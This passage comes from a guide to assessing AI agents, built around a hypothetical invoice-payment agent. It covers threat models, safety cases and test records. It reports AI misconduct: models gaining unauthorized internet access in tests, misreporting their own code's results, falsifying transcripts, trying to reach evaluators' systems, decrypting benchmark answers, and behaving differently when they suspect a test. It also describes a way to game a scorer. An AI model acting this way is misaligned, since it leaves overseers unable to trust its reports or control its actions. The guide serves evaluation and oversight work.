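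STPA takes more time and skill than going through a list, and it depends on an accurate diagram of who controls what. Analysts may also miss causes they have never heard of, such as memory poisoning. For an agent that moves money, the company should use both. It can start with the losses, which give the threat model its structure, and then check OWASP's list for causes it missed. For a low-stakes agent that only drafts replies for a person to send, the list may be enough.

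### Eleven tools in the document, fourteen in the system

The assessor's most productive check is often to compare the description with the live permissions. At the invoice company, the assessor asks the IT department to export everything the agent's credentials permit, and watches the export. It shows 14 tools, while the description names only 11.

The finance team wrote the description from the harness's settings, which do offer the model 11 tools. But the IT department had given the agent's account a general "finance operations" role with three more permissions: reading payroll records, sending mail from the accounts address and editing the supplier register. If the agent can run code or contact other systems directly, the harness's tool list doesn't stop it from using these permissions. OWASP warns that agents can inherit excessive permissions from user sessions and service tokens.

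Editing the register is the worst of the three because it defeats a control. The threat model relies on the payment software to pay only registered accounts, which works as long as the agent can't register one. A forged invoice could now lead the agent to change a supplier's account and then pay it, and the payment software would allow the payment. Nobody would review the change if the invoice was for less than 5,000 euros. On a larger invoice, the approver would see an account number that matched the register. OWASP notes that, in general, agents can chain tools in ways that get around the restrictions on each one.

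The mismatch contradicts the claim that the deployed agent is the documented one, but it doesn't show that the agent used the extra permissions. To find out, the assessor can search the register's own history for changes by the agent's account. Even if there are none, the company lacked a control it said it had.

A live export also shows the system's configuration only on the day someone made it. If the claim covers April to June and the assessor visits in July, the company could have removed the three permissions the day before the visit, so the assessor needs the history of permission changes for the whole quarter. Matching tool counts prove little, because the document and the system could both list 14 tools while the payment tool's real limit was ten times the documented one.

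### Tracing threats and checking dates

For each threat, the assessor should find the control in the running system and then the test that exercises it. A good way to check the test is to turn off the control in a copy of the system and run the test again. If the forged invoices still aren't paid, something else stopped them, and the test doesn't show whether the control works. The assessor should also trace each tool to the threats that involve it. In the example, three tools would have no listed threats.

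The company should write the threat model before launch, because it can't use one written afterwards to decide what to build. The date on the cover is weak evidence of when it was written. A copy that the company sent to its insurer before launch is better evidence, since the company can't change the insurer's copy.

The assessor should also check what changed after each listed incident. If an incident required no change, the company should have recorded why. If a forged invoice got through in May and the threat model has not changed since February, either the threat model already covered the forgery and the control against it failed, or nobody reviewed the threat model after the incident.

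In its post, the Cloud Security Alliance argues that threat models go stale as soon as they are written, and proposes automated threat modeling with each software change. That should help keep the document current, but it also makes a recent date on it less informative, because a program can produce a new version every night without anyone reading it.

### Signs of theater

A threat model that repeats OWASP's ten headings in order, with a sentence such as "we apply least privilege" under each, could belong to any company. The assessor can test for this by replacing the company's name with another and checking whether any statement becomes false. Using the list is reasonable, and OWASP (2025) describes it as a "clear starting point", but the threat model also needs to include details of this deployment, such as the supplier register and the 5,000-euro threshold.

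A threat model that lists no rejected designs should also prompt questions, because people who think seriously about what could go wrong usually decide against something. The invoice company, for example, might have planned to let the agent update bank details from suppliers' emails, then dropped the idea. A company can invent such a story later, so the assessor should look for evidence elsewhere, such as a permission that the IT department withdrew before launch. A very simple agent may have no rejected designs, so their absence alone doesn't show that the threat model is inadequate.

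The clearest sign of an inadequate threat model is that it leaves no remaining risk, or rates every remaining risk "low" without defining low. Suppose the bank lets the agent pay a total of at most 10,000 euros a day to accounts it has never paid before, and staff review those payments every five working days. A forger using such accounts could take up to 50,000 euros before a review. If the threat model states that figure, the company has to argue that it can bear the loss, and the assessor can ask who agreed to it.

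## The safety case: the argument that joins the documents

If the invoice company states that a forger could take up to 50,000 euros, it also has to explain why the loss couldn't be larger and why it should keep using the agent despite that risk. Neither a threat model nor a verdict on a single claim explains this. Engineers in dangerous industries explain it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

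*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Healthcare, car making and high-rise building have since adopted them. They suit regulators who set a goal and leave the method to the operator. A prescriptive rule might require a particular valve, whereas a goal-setting rule requires the operator to keep the risk of fire acceptably low and explain how. No accepted standard prescribes the controls for a safe payment agent, so the invoice company has to explain how it keeps the agent's risks acceptably low.

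### The parts of a case

ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, describes the main parts of a safety case. The case starts with a goal, such as safe operation in a particular setting. Claims state the properties the system needs to meet the goal, and often divide into narrower subclaims. Evidence consists of records from building and using the system, and arguments explain why the evidence supports a claim. Assumptions are claims the writer accepts without further support. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the goal at the top and the evidence at the leaves.

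Writers sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published example that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, so the reader has to guess how the evidence supports the claim. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it filed its forged-invoice tests under "the agent pays only real suppliers" without explaining why its forgeries resemble the ones criminals would send.

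A small safety case for the invoice agent could have this top claim: "Version 13 of the deployment is safe enough to pay suppliers from July to September 2026, because no single fraud or fault will cost more than 50,000 euros before someone stops it." The argument splits this claim into parts, one for each way the company could lose money according to the threat model.

| Subclaim | Document under it | What could defeat it |
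|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent makes no large payment without a person's approval | The bank's payment list for April to June, matched with the authorization server's grants | Approvers click without reading the invoice |
| 2. Money goes only to accounts in the supplier register | The payment software's settings and the forged-invoice tests | The tests ran on a copy with stricter settings |
| 3. The agent can't change the register | An export of its permissions, made after the IT department withdrew the right to edit | The agent can reach a manager's login |
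| 4. False small invoices can't add up to more than 50,000 euros before someone notices | None | Eleven false invoices for 4,900 euros each |
| 5. The deployment won't change during the quarter without a new review | The company's review rules and the vendor's promise to announce changes | The vendor replaces the model without notice |

Nothing supports the fourth subclaim. A registered cleaning company could send eleven bills for work it never did and collect 53,900 euros. Each bill would be too small to need approval, and the bank's daily limit applies only to accounts the agent has never paid. The warehouse's records might expose a false bill for goods, but they don't cover cleaning. The company using the agent could cap the total it pays each supplier without approval, or it could rewrite the top claim to state the larger possible loss and name the person who accepted it.

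This gap would be easy to miss without the safety case. The evidence file already contains a policy, a threat model, test results and three months of bank records, so it would look complete to anyone who wasn't trying to connect each document to a claim.

The case also depends on assumptions that aren't in the table. The bank must carry out orders correctly, and the register must have been accurate at the start of July. The case uses spring records to predict the summer, which works only if forgers and suppliers behave much as they did before. The five subclaims must also cover every serious route to a loss. The evidence for that is the threat model, so any route missing from it will also be missing from the case.

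A long chain of claims can make readers overconfident. Suppose the company fills the gap, and the assessor is then 95% confident in each of the five subclaims. If the subclaims fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A reader who sees five well-supported subclaims may be much more confident than that.

### Reasons the argument could fail

A reason to doubt a safety case is called a defeater. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein distinguish defeaters by what they attack. Suppose the company claims that payments go only to registered accounts. To test this, it sent its agent 200 forged invoices with new account numbers, and the payment software paid none of them. A bank record of a payment to an unregistered account would rebut the claim. Proof that someone had edited the test results would undermine the evidence. The company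 might also discover that all 200 forgeries used account numbers that don't exist, which any bank would reject. The results would then be genuine and the claim might still be true, but the results would no longer support it.

An assessor could easily miss the problem with the account numbers, because every document involved is accurate. The problem becomes visible only when someone asks why the evidence should support the claim.

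*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to characterize and manage defeaters. In a simple version, the invoice company could record each doubt, who raised it, what answered it and when someone last checked the answer. It should also record the doubts it couldn't answer. The doubt about whether the vendor will change the model without notice may remain unanswered for as long as the company rents the model, and the people who rely on the case should know that.

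### From models to deployed agents

Most early proposals for AI safety cases concerned models. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts a developer's possible arguments into four groups: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that the model could cause one but is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how companies and governments could use such cases. Feakins and colleagues report that the influential International AI Safety Report and Singapore Consensus rely on these papers to define safety cases, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

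For the invoice agent, the company is left with the argument from controls, because the others are hard to use. The agent has to be able to pay suppliers, so the company can't argue that it is unable to pay the wrong ones. The company also didn't train the model and can't examine how trustworthy it is. An AI adviser would need its own safety case.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works out an argument of this kind for why a hypothetical agent inside an AI company would not leak sensitive information. A red team (people who play the attacker) builds models that deliberately try to leak data in an imitation of the real workplace. The developer then has to show that the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the controls work at least as well in deployment as in the test, and that its predictions from the test are cautious.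 The invoice company could easily have got the comparison with deployment wrong by testing an agent with the 11 tools in the harness's settings when the live agent's account had permission to use 14.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent at an invented firm, RobotCorp. It covers two pathways to harm, one through the code in the firm's products and one outside it, and includes defeaters alongside the claims. RobotCorp's managers need the case to decide whether to fund more work, so it supports only the claim that the firm could make a safety case once it has put the controls in place and gathered satisfactory evidence. An assessor should check which decision a safety case was meant to support, because someone at RobotCorp could present the same document a year later as proof that the agent is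 safe to use.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only within stated constraints. The invoice company's top claim is the second kind, because it depends on a particular version of the agent, a daily limit at the bank and a regular review by staff. If the bank raises the limit from 10,000 to 30,000 euros a day, the old case no longer supports the deployment, even though the agent hasn't changed. The people who maintain the case need to hear about such changes, including any the company doesn't consider changes to its AI.

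Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the practice behind it. In their view, the AI literature mostly argues that a finished system is safe because its developers tested it and found no problem. Aerospace engineers test how engines withstand bird strikes, but their safety case for an engine also depends on decisions made throughout its design. A safety case for an AI system should likewise begin with development and continue until the system is retired.

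The comparison with engines is limited because engineers can calculate the strain on a turbine blade, but nobody can yet calculate how a model will respond to an unfamiliar invoice. Model developers therefore have to rely more on tests. The objection applies with more force to deployers, because they make ordinary design decisions. If a payment tool accepts only supplier IDs, the agent can't pass it a forged account number. That restriction is better evidence of safety than 500 tests in which the agent could have passed one on and didn't.

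### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared over the previous few years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably touched an exposed hot-air duct. He found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The actual case was full of errors. BAE Systems handed over its part of the work in 2004 with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell its customer how many remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

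Haddon-Cave traced these failures partly to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for exercises that only confirm what an organization already thinks.

The invoice company could make the same mistake after a year without a known loss. Its staff could point to 24,000 payments, but that record would look the same if the cleaning company had been sending false bills all along, because nobody checks its bills. An assessor can start by counting the unresolved hazards, which would have given reason to doubt the Nimrod case in 2004. The assessor can also ask the clerk who deals with rejected invoices whether the invoice company's safety case describes how people actually do the work.

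Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand, and produced within the organization. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that their writers would think about danger instead of proving safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the risk case. They criticize AI researchers for suggesting that reviewers examine a risk case alongside a safety case, when its designers meant it as a replacement.

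### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to asking people to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias will lead them to look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a related complaint about AI safety cases. As Feakins and colleagues summarize it, he thinks safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

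Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This fairly describes good practice, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson, who worries about how people behave when they need a case to pass. At the invoice company, for example, the finance director has already told customers that the agent is safe, so an employee who finds a serious problem with the case has to contradict the director.

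Other replies try to build doubt into the method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto*, ask the people who write a case to search for defeaters and resolve them. They also weigh evidence by comparing how well it fits the claim with how well it fits the opposite claim, much like the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

Writing down defeaters helps only if people look for serious ones. The invoice company could list 30 doubts that it can easily answer, such as whether the bank has a backup generator, and leave out the doubt about small invoices. It would do better to give the case to someone who gains by finding a flaw, such as its insurer, which would have to pay for the fraud. The insurer should write its own list of doubts before seeing the company's, since people who read a list first tend to think along the same lines.

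Researchers have also used language models to suggest defeaters, for example in *CoDefeater* (2024). This could give a small company a cheap first list. A model given only the written case could suggest excess permissions as a possible problem, but it couldn't detect that this agent's account came with a general finance role.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and companies that write good cases probably differ from others in many ways, so a fair comparison would be difficult. Research on the arguments themselves gives some reason for caution. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) surveyed real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) reviewed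 methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a case. It showed that the methods could give implausible results and that their inventors had usually supported them with an example instead of an experiment.

An assessor should therefore give a company little credit for having a safety case, and should distrust a figure such as "94% confidence" on its cover. The 77% calculated for the invoice agent is a useful warning about long chains of claims, but it doesn't measure safety. The better reason to write a safety case is that it shows other people where to look for errors, which helps only if someone checks it.

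### What a reviewer can learn from the argument alone

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that resemble safety cases. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (roughly, models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) makes eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. One is that the threat modeling is sufficient, which the invoice company's case must also assume. The section also lists limitations that amount to unresolved defeaters, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

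Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

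A reviewer in this position can test whether the conclusions follow from the reasons given. Anthropic claims that unknown severe misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". It supports this with four subclaims, two of which conclude that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one. Four independent findings that each halved the odds of a problem would together reduce them to a sixteenth, but the reduction could be much smaller if all four shared a weakness. If models can recognize tests, for instance, that could weaken both Anthropic's assessment of its current models and the lessons it draws from earlier ones. A reviewer can raise this doubt without seeing any internal data, but needs the data to find out how much it matters.

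An earlier review shows more clearly what extra access can add. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

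Some of the problems METR found were in the reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields without arguing for the connection. It also tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

Documents and answers that Anthropic shared privately revealed other problems. On the survey's most important question, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey also described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people toward low answers. Anthropic asked five employees to clarify initial answers that had implied more risk. It reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but it told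 METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Readers could not have found this error from the report alone.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. It judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish that conclusion. For each major claim, METR separately rated the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement.

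METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data about the August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The review covered a different section from the one Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, so it doesn't show how more access would have affected their findings.

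The company that writes a safety case can be wrong about its own controls. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that filters dangerous content, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The disclosure led to a worse rating, applied retroactively, for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who read about the filter during those months could not have told from the text that part of it wasn't working.

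The invoice company's assessor would face the same limits with only the written case. The assessor could see that nothing supports the fourth subclaim, and could ask why payments in spring should predict payments in summer. But the assessor would need an export of the agent's live permissions to find that it could edit the supplier register. An assessor who has read only the case should say so at the top of the review, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, because a customer who sees the word "reviewed" will probably assume that someone checked the system too.

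## Test records: what results before launch can show

The invoice company's safety case rests partly on tests, which the company sums up in one sentence: "Before launch, the agent handled 600 test invoices, including 200 forgeries, and made no wrong payments." Even if this is true, the assessor can't tell from it whether the tested agent is the one now in use, how good the forgeries were, or how many batches the company ran before it got one with no wrong payments. Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that developers' public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test.

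### What a usable record holds

| Part | What the invoice company should hand over | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system version | The model, prompt, tools, permissions and approval gates of version 13 | Rerun the test |
| Tasks | All 600 invoices as files, with the correct action for each | Rerun the test |
| Environment | The test bank, supplier register and mailbox, with their network settings | Rerun the test |
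| Scoring code | The program that decides whether a payment was wrong | Rerun the test, or rescore the old runs |
| Full transcripts | Everything the agent read, wrote and did in each run | Read what happened |
| List of every run | Failed, crashed and discarded runs too, with the reason for each discard | Read whether the company selected its results |
| Pass criteria | The thresholds, with proof that they predate the test | Read whether the company moved the target |

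The people running a test can be wrong about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A record based on the instructions would have listed the environment as offline, so the assessor should ask for settings exported from the test system.

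The scoring code matters because the agent may be able to influence what the code reads. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, advises reviewers to ask of each input to the scorer, "what if the agent controlled this?" Suppose the invoice company's scorer looks for the word "refused" in the agent's log. An agent that logged a refusal and paid anyway would pass the test. The scorer should read the test bank's ledger instead.

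Transcripts have to include the agent's actions as well as its explanations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. Some of the runs the grader flagged looked like false alarms based on the model's account of them, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Agents have also falsified transcripts during an evaluation, so the agent should not have access to the recording software.

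A set of transcripts can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set that the scan had missed, which staff discovered while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

A discarded run may contain the most important result of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. The tested model tried to cheat, and went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A tester could reasonably leave an impossible task out of the average score, but an assessor would need a record of the run to learn what the model did.

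*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a paper that reports when its pass criteria were set. The benchmark, which is also behind Zhao's test of 1,187 agent configurations, scores methods that try to predict, partway through a run, whether an agent will fail. The researchers compared these scores with a bar of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one collection of runs, they fixed the comparisons before scoring, and no method's estimated score reached the bar. On another, they chose the comparisons after seeing the scores, and some estimates crossed it. The data may explain the difference, but the researchers call the second set of results exploratory. An assessor should do the same for any results judged against a threshold chosen after the test.

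### Rerunning the test

An assessor who has the system version, tasks, environment and scoring code can rerun the tests. With just the transcripts, run list and pass criteria, the assessor can only review the original results, but that may be enough to show that the company misreported them.

Zhao published a rerun of the CatchBench configuration test that fixes the version of every piece of software it depends on. The rerun takes about a second and reproduced the original output byte for byte, which is possible because the program doesn't call a model. An agent's rerun will rarely match so closely, since models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assessor should compare failure rates instead. If the invoice company reported no failures in 600 runs and a rerun of the same size had six, the assessor should be suspicious. If the agent hadn't changed, all six failures would land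 in the rerun by chance only one time in 64.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising computing costs and the pace of AI development are making it harder for researchers to evaluate the most advanced models. Cost should be less of a problem when rerunning a test on 600 invoices. A more likely obstacle is that the vendor has withdrawn the tested model. Nobody could then rerun the test, and the assessor would have only the old transcripts.

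The company also has few established evaluation practices to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide covering language models and agents, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### What 600 clean runs can show

Even if the record is complete and the agent made no wrong payments in 600 runs, its true failure rate could be above zero, because a rare failure may not occur in a test of that size.

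Let p be the chance that the agent gets one invoice wrong. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

For 600 clean runs, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. At that rate the agent would make an average of 30 wrong payments on the quarter's 6,000 invoices. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails once in a thousand invoices. To bring the limit down to one wrong payment a quarter, the company would need 18,000 clean runs.

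The assessor needs the discarded runs because dropping a single failed run would make the agent look much safer. One failure in 600 runs raises the limit to about 0.8%, or 47 wrong payments a quarter. Repeating the whole test can mislead even more. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 600 runs with no failures. If the company runs 20 batches, it has roughly a 64% chance of getting at least one clean batch to put in the evidence file.

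### How agents break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the agent faces the same conditions in use as in the test. Both assumptions often fail for agents.

Suppose the company made its 600 invoices from 20 templates, changing only names and amounts, so that each template has 30 copies. If the agent misreads one copy it will probably misread others, and the 600 runs contain much less information than they seem to. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

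effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of copies per template and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for copies that always succeed or fail together. With ρ at 0.5, the 600 runs give about as much information as 39 independent ones. The upper limit rises to about 7.5%, or 450 wrong payments a quarter. The correction is rough for rare failures, and the company will seldom know ρ, but it can report the number of templates. Memory causes a similar problem, because an agent that stores a false note about a supplier may then mishandle every later invoice from that supplier.

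Forgeries also made up a third of the test invoices, whereas almost all the invoices the company receives are presumably genuine. The 400 genuine test invoices give a limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, so the company should report about 45 possible wrong payments a quarter instead of 30. For the 200 forgeries, the limit is 1.5%.

That 1.5% applies only to forgeries like the ones in the test. A real forger can learn from each refusal, change the invoice and try again. If each attempt had a 1.5% chance of success, a forger who made 200 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and could then send more invoices like it. A low failure rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attacker who adapts.

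Conditions also change after launch. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid, and that they lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The invoice company could make its test results expire when version 13 is no longer in use.

### What a pooled score can hide

A company may report a single score for a test that mixes very different tasks. Zhao's rerun of CatchBench shows what this can conceal. The overall F1 score of 0.654 for the rules that spot excess permissions hides results from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources. Flagging every configuration is again the baseline:

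| Data source | How the researchers got the correct answers | Flag everything | Rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Language models judged | 0.154 | 0.411 | +0.257 |
| crewai | Language models judged | 0.388 | 0.448 | +0.060 |
| mcp | Language models judged | 0.654 | 0.644 | −0.010 |
| sweagent | Permissions unused in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 | −0.004 |
| synthetic | Researchers added excess permissions | 0.763 | 0.842 | +0.079 |
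| injecagent | Researchers relabeled a list of tools | 0.750 | 0.961 | +0.211 |

The rules score lowest on n8n, but that is also where they improve most on the baseline, which flags everything. The baseline does badly there because excess permissions are rarer. On mcp the rules score much higher but do slightly worse than the baseline. A buyer who saw only the rules' scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that the rules help more on mcp than on n8n.

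Even the 0.961 is doubtful, because Zhao and colleagues found that in every injecagent configuration the permission the task needs is listed first. A rule that looks only at position finds all 510 excess permissions without a false alarm. A high score on this source may therefore reflect how the data was assembled. The way the researchers labeled permissions can also inflate scores. Where they counted a permission as excessive because two language models agreed that it was, either of those models would find every excess permission if it took the test. The invoice company would have the same problem if it used its agent's own model to decide which test invoices were forged.

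The company's claim of "no wrong payments" would also be true of an agent that refused every invoice. So the assessor should ask how many of the 400 genuine invoices the agent paid correctly, and report that figure alongside the result for the forgeries.

A score also has to measure something the company cares about. Zhao quotes a warning from a NIST draft, AI 200-2, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". NIST announced the draft in August in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organization's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Each assessment puts a system through "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The invoice company might design an event around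 the loss it fears, money sent to a forger, before looking for an existing benchmark.

The framework is deliberately flexible, so an assessor can't assume that a company that followed it kept a usable test record. Zhao proposed in a comment that evaluation records name what was tested. NIST took comments until 6 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

### Agents that suspect a test

More runs can't correct for an agent that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and it is now common in the most advanced models. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, states that a pre-release version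 of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one alignment test. Switching to a Chinese model may not avoid the problem. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

The 96% figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did, but Anthropic's own audit comes closer. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic examined the model's internal states and had a judge score each transcript. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size,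 so readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied at OpenAI behaved worse in tests than in similar situations in real use, although an assessor might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The comparison covered long tasks in which agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

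The Fable 5.2 experiment by peralice seems to conflict with this. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line to say that the test environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The two studies may be compatible, because the added line gives the model a hint about the test's purpose as well as its existence. The experiment covers one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

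Test results can therefore err in either direction, and the assessor should find out whether the agent could have guessed it was being tested. The invoice company's forgeries, for example, might carry account numbers that don't exist or come from a supplier called "Test Ltd". The company could run each forgery with and without such clues and report both results. If the results differ, the agent is sensitive to the clues, but even if they match, it may have recognized the test both times. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios and whether they could distinguish evaluation from deployment.

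Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. The invoice company can't grant this access because it rents its model. But its payment software can't detect that it is being tested, so a test of the software's block on unregistered accounts is much more likely than a test of the model to predict what will happen in use.

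### Real invoices and secret tests

Tests drawn from real use help with the unrealistic mix and the clues. The company could take 600 invoices at random from last quarter and run them through a copy of the system. The sample would probably include the smudged scans and odd currencies that test writers forget. But if one invoice in a thousand is forged, a random sample of 600 has about a 55% chance of containing no forgeries, so the company would still have to add some. Last quarter's invoices also can't include an attack that criminals invent next month. And the invoices contain suppliers' bank details, which the company may have to replace without making the invoices look artificial.

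The assessor can also write tests and keep them secret until the day of testing, so that the company can't adjust its agent to the questions and the agent can't look up the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognized a public test of web searching and decrypted the test's answers.

NIST's AITE program tests models in a sequestered environment, on datasets their developers haven't seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The program began with image analysis, and one test on images of genetic data has 10,000 trials, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. An invoice test would be harder to keep secret because the agent needs the company's mailbox, register and payment software, and the company's systems would then hold copies of the invoices. The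 assessor should therefore plan to use each set of invoices only once. Even if the data stays secret, a model may suspect that it is being tested.

### Runs attested by secure hardware

When an assessor can't be present, secure hardware can provide evidence of which program ran. Some processors have a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner can't change without being detected. The processor computes a hash of the program loaded there and signs it, together with the program's output, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The assessor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed test program. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the company can't have written the results by hand.

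In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) give such evidence the highest grade on their 0-to-3 scale because it holds up even if someone tries to fabricate a record from the start. They give an agent's own account of its work a 0. They also warn that a high grade for a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, the hardware would attest the test record even if all 200 forgeries were easy to spot.

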